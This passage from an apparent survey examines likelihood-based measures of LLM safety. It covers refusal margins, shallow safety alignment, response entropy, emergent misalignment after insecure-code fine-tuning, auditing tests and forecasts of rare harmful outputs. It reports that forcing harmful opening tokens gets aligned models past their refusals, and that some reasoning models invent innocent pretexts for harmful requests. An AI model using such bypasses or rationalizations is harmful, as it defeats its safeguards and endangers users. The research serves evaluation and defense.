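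A list of stock refusal openings can cover most of a model's refusals at one temperature but miss many at another. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) studied harmful prompts that Qwen2.5 7B refused when it always wrote the most probable token. At a temperature of 1, 75.8% of the model's refusals began with a listed opening, compared with 51.1% at a temperature of 2. Even at a temperature of 1, 4.3% of sampled answers were coherent and did not refuse. A model can therefore favor refusal on a prompt and still sometimes comply.

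Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prefix Probing*, replaced single tokens with whole openings and had a program search for them. Their score for a prompt is

score = average log-probability per token of the refusing openings − the same average for the agreeing openings

The researchers used five openings of each kind. The search for them started from 30 harmful and 30 harmless prompts labeled by people. It extended candidate openings one token at a time and kept those whose likelihood differed most between the two groups of prompts. The researchers then removed weak or redundant openings by hand.

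For some models, the choice of openings greatly affected how well the score separated harmful from harmless prompts. The table shows the results averaged over five datasets.

| Model | AUROC, hand-written openings | AUROC, searched openings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.912 | 0.915 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.685 | 0.871 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.654 | 0.827 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.299 | 0.840 |

With hand-written openings such as "Sorry, I can't assist with this request", the score for Qwen3 8B was worse than guessing and tended to rank harmless prompts as more harmful than harmful ones. Yang and colleagues found that openings suited to reasoning models transfer poorly to ordinary chat models, and vice versa, which they attribute to differences in how the two kinds of model generate text. The refusing openings that the search found for Qwen3 8B include "Harming" and "Hateful", which are hardly refusals. This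 suggests that for this model the score mostly reflects whether the model is likely to name a harm.

Prefix Probing screens users' prompts well. Its average F1 score was between 78.6 and 86.1 on eight models, while a perplexity filter on the same models never exceeded 36.9. Its best score, with Qwen2.5 72B, was slightly above the 85.6 of the best of nine dedicated safety classifiers. But a model can recognize that a prompt is harmful and still give a harmful answer. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues asked models whether prompts were unsafe and then had them answer the same prompts normally. This happened on about 5% of the harmful prompts.

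The tool's mistakes might be more useful for evaluating models than its successes. When a harmful prompt gets a low score, the tool has missed it, but the low score also means that the model is more likely to comply than refuse. An evaluator looking for unsafe behavior would want to read the answers to those prompts first.

### Safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens

The opening of an answer is informative partly because standard safety training changes that part most. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on 330 harmful instructions. The aligned Llama model began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the aligned Gemma model began 96.7% with "I am unable".

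They then took the base models and forced their answers to begin with a refusal. GPT-4 judged the results.

| Base model | Harmful answers, no forced opening | Harmful answers after "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.6% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 85.4% | 1.0% |

Starting the response with a few words of refusal made an unaligned model look about as safe as an aligned one, because text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore produce refusals by making "I cannot" likely enough at the start, since the model already learned in pretraining how to continue from there.

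To see whether real models work this way, Qi and colleagues supplied harmful answers to the same instructions and compared the aligned and base models' predictions at each position. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σᵢ p_aligned(token i) · log( p_aligned(token i) / p_base(token i) )

D is 0 when the two models make identical predictions. In both model families, D was far higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer had begun, the aligned model predicted the rest much as the base model did. Consistent with this, when the researchers forced an aligned model's answer to begin with the first tokens of a harmful one, the share of harmful outputs rose quickly from near zero to more than 50%.

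Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training data. People who write example refusals don't begin them with half a harmful answer, and a model that learns to refuse from the first word rarely produces a harmful opening that training could penalize. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also argues that early tokens receive stronger gradients, the signals used to adjust a model during training, because they influence every later prediction. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) mathematically derives a similar concentration on early tokens.

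The refusal margin is measured at the position where this training has had its greatest effect, so it doesn't measure what the model would do after starting a harmful response. Two models could have the same margin even if one returns to refusing after ten harmful tokens and the other, which is much less safe, finishes the instructions.

Developers can train models to suppress unsafe text more strongly later in a response, which adds to the difference that the margin misses. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order in which models saw their training examples. This raised average suppression at token positions 20 to 100 across three models to 9.0, compared with 3.3 under standard training. The models also resisted forced harmful openings better. Suppression grew at the first tokens too, so a first-token margin might widen, but it would not measure the improvement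 at later positions.

For some newer designs, the first token is the wrong place to measure confidence in refusing. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment of the conversation and then a token that commits it to a decision. The effect of training peaks around that decision token, while the first token only begins the assessment. Reasoning models pose a similar problem because their reasoning can lead them to comply. Yong and Bach found that after further training on harmless math or code, reasoning models sometimes invented innocent explanations for harmful requests, for example that someone asking how to steal customers' card details was a security professional testing defenses. A margin at the first token of the chain of thought is measured before the model has written any of this reasoning.

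Token probabilities also don't contain everything a model has computed about harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models' internal activations distinguished harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the answers went on. The distinction was clear when the researchers inserted the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, but much weaker at the answer's own tokens. Evaluators who can read activations may therefore find signs of harm that are hard to see in the text being generated.

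### Response entropy

Averaging over the whole answer avoids the dependence on a single position. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, define response entropy for an answer o of T tokens to a prompt q as

H̄(o | q) = (1/T) Σₜ H(t)

where H(t) is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities at position t, given the prompt and the answer so far. The calculation needs no list of refusal words. It does need the model's full probabilities at every position, and an answer to compute them on.

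In tests of four aligned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 jailbreak attempts, each model's harmful answers had higher average entropy than its safe ones. The table also gives Cohen's d, the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of values within a group, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. The last column follows from the KS statistic and is not in the paper.

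| Model | Mean entropy, safe | Mean entropy, harmful | Gap | Cohen's d (size) | KS | Best balanced accuracy (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 1.161 | 0.684 | 1.02 | 0.569 | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.668 | 1.158 | 0.490 | 0.58 | 0.303 | 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.911 | 1.413 | 0.502 | 0.94 | 0.528 | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.651 | 1.016 | 0.365 | 0.83 | 0.476 | 73.8% |

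Shen and colleagues call entropy a reliable signal of safety, and by the usual conventions three of the four effect sizes are large. But a large difference between averages can leave a lot of overlap, and the KS statistic shows how much. For a given cutoff, take the share of safe answers below it and subtract the share of harmful answers below it. KS is the largest difference that any cutoff can produce. If everything below the cutoff counts as safe, then

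balanced accuracy = ½ · (share of safe answers below + share of harmful answers above) = ½ · (1 + KS)

Balanced accuracy gives safe and harmful answers equal weight, so guessing scores 50%. The best possible cutoff reaches about 65% for the weakest model and 78% for the strongest. Finding that cutoff requires labeled answers, and a cutoff chosen without labels could not do better on the same data.

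When most answers are safe, errors of this size produce many false alarms. Qwen2.5 3B resisted 84.7% of jailbreaks in the paper's main test, so about 15% of its answers were harmful. If a cutoff correctly classified 76.4% of the safe answers and the same share of the harmful ones, only about 37% of the answers it flagged would be harmful.

Response entropy is even less useful for ranking models by safety. Of the four models, Llama 3.2 3B resisted the most jailbreaks (95.6%), but its entropy was the worst at separating safe answers from harmful ones. Fixed entropy cutoffs don't transfer between models either. A cutoff of 0.8 would classify the average safe answer from Qwen2.5 3B as harmful.

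### Are refusals low in entropy because they are safe, or because they are formulaic?

Shen and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that models "know" when they should refuse. On their account, safety training concentrates probability on a set of refusal templates, and a jailbreak pushes the model away from them into unfamiliar, harmful text. The simpler explanation is that refusals are short stock phrases, and a model is confident in any phrase it has memorized. If so, response entropy detects formulaic text and is related to safety only because aligned models happen to refuse in stock phrases.

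Length alone could produce part of the gap. Suppose a model's first ten tokens have an entropy of 0.2 each and all later tokens have 1.2, regardless of the answer's content. A 20-token refusal then averages 0.7 and a 300-token set of instructions averages about 1.17, even though the model was equally confident at every position the two share. The examples in the paper's appendix fit this pattern: the refusals are a sentence or two long, and the harmful answers are much longer. *PEAR* (2025) found that average entropy also rises with length when reasoning models solve math problems, which don't involve harm.

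Shen and colleagues also plotted entropy by position and found that refusals had lower entropy from the first tokens, so length alone can't explain the difference. Stock phrases would produce this pattern, because they are predictable from the start.

Another of their results counts against the simplest version of the stock-phrase explanation. When they grouped tokens by type, entropy was lowest for refusing words, higher for general vocabulary and highest for agreeing words. "Sure" and "Certainly" are stock openings too, so under that explanation they should also have low entropy. One possible reason they don't is that jailbreaks often leave a model with similar probabilities of refusing and agreeing. If "I" and "Sure" each have a probability of one half, the entropy at that position is 0.69, and this uncertainty is relevant to safety. But one such position adds only about 0.002 to the average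 of a 300-token answer. The gaps in the table are hundreds of times larger, so most of the difference has to come from the rest of the text. The agreeing group also contains "make", "build", "create" and "steps", which appear throughout ordinary instructions.

A model can also be confident without refusing. In the SENTRY tests, Mistral 7B complied with most plainly harmful requests despite low uncertainty scores.

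The published comparison of safe and harmful answers lacks a useful control group: ordinary answers to harmless requests. If a soup recipe had about the same entropy as an equally long recipe for a poison, response entropy would separate refusals from long answers rather than safe text from harmful text. A second control would be refusals that avoid the usual wording. Their entropy should stay low if recognizing harm is what lowers it, and rise if the cause is repeated stock phrases. On current evidence, stock phrases explain more of the entropy gap between safe and harmful answers than recognizing harm does, though probably not all of it.

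### Training a model to be more confident

Shen and colleagues also used low entropy as a reward in training, with striking results. Their method, Safety Instincts Reinforcement Learning (SIRL), works as follows:

1. The model writes four answers to a prompt.
2. Each answer receives a reward equal to its response entropy with a minus sign, r = −H̄.
3. The method subtracts the average reward of the four answers and divides by their standard deviation.
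4. Training makes the answers with positive results more probable and the others less probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

For example, if three refusals have entropies of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 and a harmful answer has an entropy of 1.3, Step 3 gives the refusals values of about 0.85, 0.57 and 0.28 and the harmful answer about −1.70. Training therefore pushes the model away from the harmful answer, even though nobody has labeled it as harmful.

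The training used about 15,000 prompts from a safety dataset, without its labels or answers. The researchers then tried 20 kinds of jailbreak on 100 harmful requests and recorded the share each model resisted. For comparison, they trained the same models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which requires pairs of better and worse answers.

| Model | Jailbreaks resisted before | After SIRL | After DPO |
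|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.3% | 99.1% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.6% | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84.7% | 98.7% | 97.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.8% | 99.9% | 96.0% |

Scores on math, coding and general reasoning mostly held steady or improved slightly. SIRL also did better than DPO on all four models without needing labeled answers.

One of the paper's tests counts an answer as a refusal if it begins with a phrase from a list, which includes "I cannot" and "Sorry" but also "Hello!" and "OpenAI". A method that makes stock refusals more common would score well on this test almost automatically. But judge models also ranked SIRL first, so the improvement doesn't depend on the list.

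The researchers changed the reward to see what drove the improvement. Rewarding high entropy lowered Llama 3.1 8B's resistance from 84.3% to 72.1%, and random rewards left it almost unchanged at 85.2%. Rewarding low perplexity raised it to 98.7%, close to the 99.1% reached by rewarding low entropy. The direction of the reward clearly matters, but the benefit isn't specific to entropy. Training the model to favor its own most predictable answers seems to be enough.

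SIRL needs a model that already refuses most of the time, because its reward contains no information about harm and strengthens whichever kind of answer is most predictable. All four models had been through alignment training and resisted at least 82.8% of the jailbreaks at the start, so their predictable answers were mostly refusals. If a model complied confidently with harmful requests, the same procedure would probably make it comply more. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of training without human labels, similarly warns that on reasoning tasks, the results of rewarding low entropy depend on the starting model's entropy, and that the training can eventually make a model overconfident.

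The improvement was also narrower than it looks in the table. No model gained as much as one percentage point on ToxiGen, which the researchers used to test whether models detect implicit toxicity. When attackers optimized their prompts against the trained models, the Qwen models resisted only 71% to 89% of attempts by the method that worked best against them, while the Llama models resisted every attempt by that method. Training also directly lowers the entropy of the model's answers, so response entropy can no longer serve as an independent check on the result.

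The method makes models refuse harmless questions if it is pushed too far. With a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model, resistance to jailbreaks rose to 99.7%, but the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell by 5.6 points. Longer training brought only small safety gains and more refusals of harmless requests, so Shen and colleagues stopped after 30 training steps, where they saw the best balance between safety and other abilities. They needed judged answers and math problems with known solutions to find that point, because entropy kept falling and couldn't be used to tell when to stop.

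## Do likelihood shifts after fine-tuning reveal lost safety?

Likelihood shifts can show that fine-tuning changed a model, but in published experiments harmless training often shifts the same likelihoods almost as much as harmful training. The usual measure is the change in the log-probability of a fixed text x after a prompt c:

shift = log p_after(x | c) − log p_before(x | c)

Comparing a model with its own earlier version avoids some problems of absolute scores. Both versions normally share a tokenizer and most of their training data. A recipe full of rare chemical names gets a low likelihood from both, so most of that effect cancels in the comparison. It doesn't cancel if the fine-tuning data contains similar wording. A model fine-tuned on chemistry textbooks might predict the recipe better while still refusing every request for it.

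A likelihood shift alone also doesn't show whether a model has become more or less safe. Suppose a model answers a dangerous request in one of three ways, and two developers each fine-tune a copy.

| Answer | Original | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusal | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Refusal with a helpline number | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Harmful instructions | 5% | 5% | 90% |

The KL divergence of the original from each copy is about 2.46, and the log-probability of the short refusal falls by 2.89 in both. Yet copy A is exactly as safe as the original, while copy B gives harmful instructions 90% of the time. So an evaluator has to specify which answers are harmful before a shift can count as a loss of safety.

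### A margin between bad and good answers

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) built that specification into a score for emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues reported this phenomenon in 2025, when they found that a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated questions, for example by praising dictators. The effect largely disappears when the training examples include a request for the same code as teaching material for a security course.

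Nadaf's main measure for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was a log-probability margin over n pairs of answers:

M = (1/n) Σᵢ [ log p(bad answer i | prompt i) − log p(good answer i | prompt i) ]

Almost none of the prompts concern code, so a rise in M after training on code means probability has moved toward bad answers on other topics. Each log-probability is summed over the answer's tokens, not averaged. M is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and an increase of one nat multiplies the odds of the bad answer relative to its paired good answer by about 2.7. Before fine-tuning, M averaged −79.4 nats over 195 pairs from 75 prompts, which indicates a strong preference for the good answers, although individual pairs ranged from −328 to 133.

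Summed log-probabilities grow in magnitude with answer length, so Nadaf matched the answers in each pair to within 96 tokens. That tolerance is fairly loose. If training raised the log-probability of every token by 0.1, a bad answer 96 tokens longer than its partner would gain 9.6 nats more than its partner, even if the model had not become more misaligned.

To choose a good and a bad reference answer for each prompt, Nadaf sampled 96 candidates from three models that other researchers had made misaligned. A judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored them from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. The bad answer had to score below 30 for alignment and the good one at least 50. Among pairs of similar length, Nadaf kept the one with the widest gap. Because both answers come from the same models, a change in writing style should affect them about equally. But the margin covers only the kinds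 of misalignment that these models produce and the judge detects, and Nadaf acknowledges the circularity.

Nadaf gives three reasons for preferring the margin to judged answers:

- The judge's alignment scores take only about ten distinct values, which makes a count of answers below 30 fragile.
- The judged counts did not separate models trained on insecure code from models trained on the educational version.
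- The margin changes smoothly with the model's weights, so a researcher can calculate how a training step will affect it.

The second reason is weak on its own, because it assumes that the two kinds of training really did affect this model differently.

The third allowed Nadaf to make a forecast before any training. Adam, a standard training algorithm, begins by moving every weight by about the same amount, up or down, in whichever direction reduces the error L on the training data. For a weight w, the forecast for prompt i is

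readingᵢ = Σ_w (∂Mᵢ/∂w) · (−sign(∂L/∂w))

The first factor is how fast the prompt's margin rises as the weight increases, and the second is the direction in which training will move the weight. A positive total means the first training step raises the margin.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on each dataset with three random seeds and measured the margins at six points between step 20 and step 375. Across the 75 prompts, the first-step reading had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with how far each margin later moved, explaining about 60% of the variation between prompts. The reading strongly predicts which prompts will move, but not which training data is dangerous. The reading from one dataset predicted movement under the other nearly as well. Insecure code had the higher reading on 69% of prompts, but the average difference was only about 7% of the level shared by both datasets.

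### Early warning or false alarm?

The margin rose under both kinds of training. The judged answers, 400 from each fine-tuned model, put the two datasets in the opposite order.

| Training data | Margin change by step 20 | Margin change by step 375 | Answers judged misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | +37.4 nats | +39.5 nats | 1.8% to 5.2% |
| Same code, educational framing | +34.5 nats | +35.0 nats | 4.5% to 8.0% |

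The margin could arguably serve as an early warning. The original model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts, while every fine-tuned model gave some. By this judge's standard, even the educational control was not harmless, so the margin correctly rose for both it and the insecure-code model. About 95% of the margin's change on insecure code occurred within the first 20 steps.

Harmless training data shifted likelihoods about as much as harmful data did, which suggests that such a shift can be a false alarm. A first training step on ordinary, well-behaved chat raised the margin slightly more than a first step on insecure code, as did a first step on insecure code whose answers Nadaf had shuffled among the prompts. In a separate experiment, Nadaf trained models on bad data from four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code) or on the same amount of benign data with the same spread.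 The bad data raised the log-probability of the bad reference answers by 128.2 nats and the benign data raised it by 115.2. But the judge found 26.9% of answers misaligned after the bad data and 1.0% after the benign data.

The full margin, which subtracts the log-likelihood of the good answers, put the bad data only about 6.3 nats ahead. Without the benign comparison, an evaluator would have seen a very large shift in both models and could easily have judged the harmless one unsafe.

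The size of a shift is also hard to interpret. A gain of 39.5 nats multiplies the odds of a bad answer relative to the safe answer it is paired with by about 10¹⁷, yet at most 5.2% of the answers from models trained on insecure code were misaligned. The odds compare only those two exact texts, not all harmful answers with all safe ones.

On this evidence, the raw margin mostly detects fine-tuning. The difference from a matched benign control is more informative. It agreed with the judge in the four-domain experiment but disagreed in the insecure-code experiment, where the difference was 4.5 nats.

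Two tests could show whether that second result was an early warning or a false alarm. If it was a warning, models trained longer on insecure code should eventually give more misaligned answers than their educational counterparts, and the prompts with the largest margin gains should be the ones that draw misaligned answers. Both tests would need more answers and raters who had no part in choosing the references. At a true rate of 5%, a sample of 400 independent answers has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, but Nadaf's 400 answers came from only eight questions, three of which never drew a misaligned answer.

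The most useful test would compare many fine-tuned models, some made less safe and some not, and check whether those with larger margin gains are also judged more harmful. The correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 is across prompts within one model, so it doesn't show whether the relationship holds across models.

### Harmless text becomes more likely too

An earlier study, *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025), shows how a persuasive example can hide this problem. It compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the aligned model, and the aligned model after fine-tuning on insecure code. Each was given the same supplied answer, in which an AI wishes it could kill people who are dangerous to it. The aligned model assigned this text a much lower likelihood than the other two, whose token probabilities were similar. Giordani takes this as a sign that fine-tuning on insecure code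 erodes alignment and lets the base model's behavior return.

Giordani then repeated the measurement on nine datasets, using 400 examples from each. The table gives the average log-probability of the supplied answers and the average entropy along them. The third column of numbers is calculated from the first two and is not in the paper.

| Supplied answers | Log-probability, aligned | Log-probability, after insecure code | Move toward zero | Entropy, aligned | Entropy, after insecure code | Entropy, base |
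|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Alpaca (harmless) | −91.1 | −39.3 | 57% | 0.74 | 0.96 | 1.44 |
| TruthfulQA (harmless) | −77.5 | −33.9 | 56% | 1.14 | 1.40 | 2.19 |
| Alpaca (harmless) | −123.9 | −81.9 | 34% | 1.11 | 1.38 | 1.98 |
| Alpaca Reward (harmless) | −183.9 | −124.3 | 32% | 1.01 | 1.21 | 1.56 |
| Insecure code | −105.4 | −18.3 | 83% | 0.65 | 0.79 | 1.14 |
| Toxic | −235.3 | −164.7 | 30% | 1.14 | 1.25 | 1.48 |
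| Anthropic HHRF (harmful) | −556.6 | −375.5 | 33% | 1.35 | 1.57 | 2.13 |
| Toxic QA | −711.7 | −635.6 | 11% | 1.09 | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Implicit Toxic | −187.1 | −100.9 | 46% | 1.30 | 1.60 | 2.11 |

Fine-tuning on insecure code made all nine kinds of text more likely. The change was very large for insecure code, as expected, because the model had trained on it. For the other four harmful datasets, the log-probability moved toward zero by an average of 30%, compared with 45% for the harmless ones. Harmless text such as children's science facts and badminton rules also became more likely, so an auditor who looked only at the harmful datasets would mistake a general shift for strong evidence of lost safety. Giordani also remarks that the harmful and harmless datasets show no significant difference.

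A change of style could explain much of this. Aligned chat models answer in a recognizable style, and short answers from other sources don't fit it. Fine-tuning on bare code may weaken that style and make all such answers more predictable.

The two measures also give conflicting results on whether the model returned to its base state. The fine-tuned model's entropy moved only 25% to 44% of the way from the aligned model's to the base model's, while its log-probabilities went beyond the base model's on eight of the nine datasets. Giordani's case for eroded alignment therefore depends more on experiments with the model's internal activations than on these likelihoods.

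### Testing whether behavior has changed

Even a good score moves a little by chance, so an auditor needs to know when a change is real. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, developed a statistical test that can stop as soon as it has enough evidence. It sends the same prompts to the old and new versions and scores each answer from 0 to 1. The auditor then, in effect, bets that the two sets of scores differ:

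new wealth = old wealth × (1 + φ(old model's score) − φ(new model's score)) / exp(ε)

Here φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier prompts how to tell the two sets apart, and ε is the amount of change the auditor will tolerate. Wealth starts at 1. If the behavior hasn't changed by more than ε, no betting strategy can increase wealth on average, and the chance of it ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore declare a change when wealth reaches 20, however many prompts that takes. If φ differed by 0.2 in the auditor's favor on every prompt and ε were 0, wealth would pass 20 after 17 prompts, but real answers are much noisier.

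Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training and saved ten altered versions of each. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples. It raised false alarms in fewer than 5% of trials when both sets of answers came from the same model.

The test needs no access to probabilities, but it still relies on labels. Richter and colleagues measured toxicity with Perspective API, an outside classifier, so the result depends on what that classifier scores as toxic. They also list deception and hallucination among the behaviors that are still hard to score.

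The test checks for change in either direction, so a model that became less toxic could also trigger it. In a second experiment, which scored translation quality, the test almost always detected the switch from Llama 3 to Aya 23, which translates considerably better. An auditor could replace the toxicity score with a likelihood score rescaled to between 0 and 1, but the 5% guarantee would then apply only to the claim that the score had changed, not that the model had become less safe.

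### Safety and capability together

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's ability to answer at all, which is easy to mistake for lost safety. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should fine-tune toward a specific, checkable skill and report the model's performance on it alongside safety. Otherwise the training settings are arbitrary, and a safety result may describe a model that no one would use.

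They fine-tuned four small models on tasks such as school math (GSM8K) and multiple-choice science (ARC), then asked them 1,840 harmful questions. The table shows some of the versions with the highest task accuracy.

| Model and task | Task accuracy, before → after | Answers judged harmful, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, GSM8K | 57.7% → 72.8% | 27.0% → 8.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, ARC | 78.2% → 86.9% | 27.0% → 48.7% |
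| Qwen3 8B, ARC | 86.4% → 91.0% | 6.8% → 35.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC | 76.4% → 85.6% | 5.1% → 6.5% |

Some of the large apparent increase in the Qwen models' harmfulness after fine-tuning on ARC, a set of school science questions, probably comes from errors by the judge model, Llama Guard 3. ARC answers are single letters, and models trained on them often replied to harmful questions with a single letter too. Llama Guard 3 marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. For Qwen3 4B, the share of answers judged harmful rose with their perplexity under GPT-2, which the researchers used as a sign of incoherence. They recommend always reporting the perplexity of a model's answers next to its safety results.

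Likelihood shifts can mislead, because a drop in the likelihood of refusing shows lost safety only if the probability has gone to harmful answers. Suppose a model refuses a request 90% of the time and gives harmful instructions 5% of the time. After training on multiple-choice questions, it answers "C" 98% of the time, refuses 1% of the time and gives harmful instructions 1% of the time. Refusal has become 90 times less likely, but harmful instructions have also become five times less likely.

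Even when a fine-tuned model answers coherently, its measured safety can depend on which harmful prompts are used. Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on GSM8K was safer than the original on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another. An evaluator using likelihoods would also have to choose between these sets.

### Does a low likelihood mean that knowledge is gone?

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, ideally leaving it as if it had never seen the data. It is a useful parallel because researchers have tested likelihood scores against models whose training they control. They commonly check whether the forbidden answer has become unlikely. For example, *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) treats a higher negative log-likelihood on questions about topics such as the Salem witch trials as a sign of successful removal.

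*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala et al., 2025) proposed two tests for such measures. Faithfulness is how well a measure separates 30 models that learned certain facts from 30 that did not, scored by AUROC. The facts concern invented authors, so models can't have learned them elsewhere. Robustness is how reliable the measure remains after the unlearned model is compressed (quantization) or briefly retrained on the facts it was meant to forget (relearning).

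Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, applied revised versions of these tests to 20 measures, using 150 unlearned models for robustness. Their relearning score compares how much a measure changes in the unlearned model (Δ_unl) and in a model that never saw the facts (Δ_ret):

R = 1 − |Δ_unl − Δ_ret| / (|Δ_unl| + |Δ_ret|)

If one epoch of retraining raises the answer's probability by 0.6 in the unlearned model but by only 0.2 in the model that never learned the fact, R is 0.5. The larger increase means the unlearned model probably retained some of the knowledge.

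| Measure | Faithfulness | Robustness to quantization | Robustness to relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.642 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.707 | 0.853 | 0.899 |
| Truth Ratio (right answer against wrong ones) | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 |
| Unlearning Depth Score | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 |

The probability a model assigns to an answer carries information about what it knows, but a low probability doesn't reliably show that the knowledge is gone. Comparing the probabilities of right and wrong answers, much as a margin compares good and bad ones, improved faithfulness but was the least robust of the four measures under relearning.

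Results also vary by type of model. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) ran a similar evaluation on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which handles images and text. Answer probability did better there, scoring 0.924 for faithfulness and 0.853 for robustness, and this time it beat the Truth Ratio on faithfulness.

Lee and colleagues' Unlearning Depth Score also uses log-probabilities, but from the original model. The researchers copy activations from the unlearned model into the original, one layer at a time, and measure how much the log-probability of the correct answer falls. They divide this drop by the drop they get when they copy in activations from a model without the knowledge. If the two drops are 0.5 and 2.0 nats, that layer scores 0.25, so most of the knowledge is still recoverable from it. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) warns that a model can pass tests of its outputs while recoverable traces remain inside,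 and recommends comparing it with a model retrained without the data.

Using a low likelihood for a harmful answer as evidence of safety has the same weakness. Fine-tuning may have made the answer unlikely after one prompt while leaving the model able to produce it after another prompt or a little more training. Safety evaluators also usually lack the reference used in the unlearning tests, a model that was never trained on the material in question. Researchers can train a small model without any text about 20 invented authors, but training a large chatbot that never learns anything dangerous is much harder.

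## Can likelihoods measure harms too rare to appear in testing?

Likelihoods can help estimate how often a model gives harmful answers that appear once in thousands of attempts, as long as a judge decides which answers are harmful. Without a judge, evaluators can compute the probability of a specific harmful text, but this may be a tiny part of the total probability of a harmful answer.

Most safety tests sample one or a few answers to each prompt, so they can miss harmful answers that are rare. Angell and colleagues tested five safety-trained models by drawing 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests, none of which contained a jailbreak. They sampled at a temperature of 1 and, for comparison, also generated one answer to each request by choosing the most probable token at each step. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

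| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B looked equally safe when each gave one answer per request. Under repeated sampling, Llama at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen, but after about 1,000 samples per request it gave them to more. A comparison based on one answer per request can therefore be wrong for a service that receives similar requests thousands of times.

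The right-hand column doesn't show how often each request succeeds. If a request has a harm probability of p, the chance of at least one harmful answer in k samples is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each sampled answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples is about 63%. A judge that misclassified one refusal in 10,000 as harmful would produce the same 63% for a model that always refused.

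Counting harmful answers among k samples estimates the harm probability p directly, but the estimate is imprecise when p is small. Its typical relative error is about 1/√(kp), or 100% in this example. Reducing that error to 10% would take a million samples for a single request. Even if none of 10,000 answers is harmful, p could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

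Developers also have too few test prompts. They may test a thousand before release, while users send millions afterward, and much of the risk may come from a few prompts missing from the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed a way to forecast how bad the worst of those later prompts will be. They call the chance that a prompt produces a given behavior its elicitation probability. For harmful behavior, this is the harm probability.

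The researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Sampling many answers to every prompt would have taken a great deal of compute, so they used two low-compute measures for most of their experiments and a more realistic measure for a smaller test.

| Measure | Cost per prompt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of one fixed harmful sentence | One pass through the model | Ignores every other way of giving the same information |
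| Probability of a key word in that sentence, given the words before it | One pass through the model | Assumes that the attacker can write the start of the model's answer |
| Share of sampled answers that contain the key word | 100 to 500 sampled answers | Expensive, and also counts a warning that mentions the key word |

Before testing with any of the three measures, an expert who knows the correct answer to a dangerous question has to put that answer into a sentence and choose the word that reveals it.

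The forecast then takes five steps:

1. Convert each prompt's elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). A higher probability gives a higher score, and the conversion spreads out very small probabilities.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, estimate the share S of all prompts that would score higher. Among 1,000 prompts, S is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 10 in 1,000 for the tenth.
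3. Fit a straight line to these ten points: log S = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected after release. This gives a forecast score of ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.
5. Convert the score back into a probability: p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

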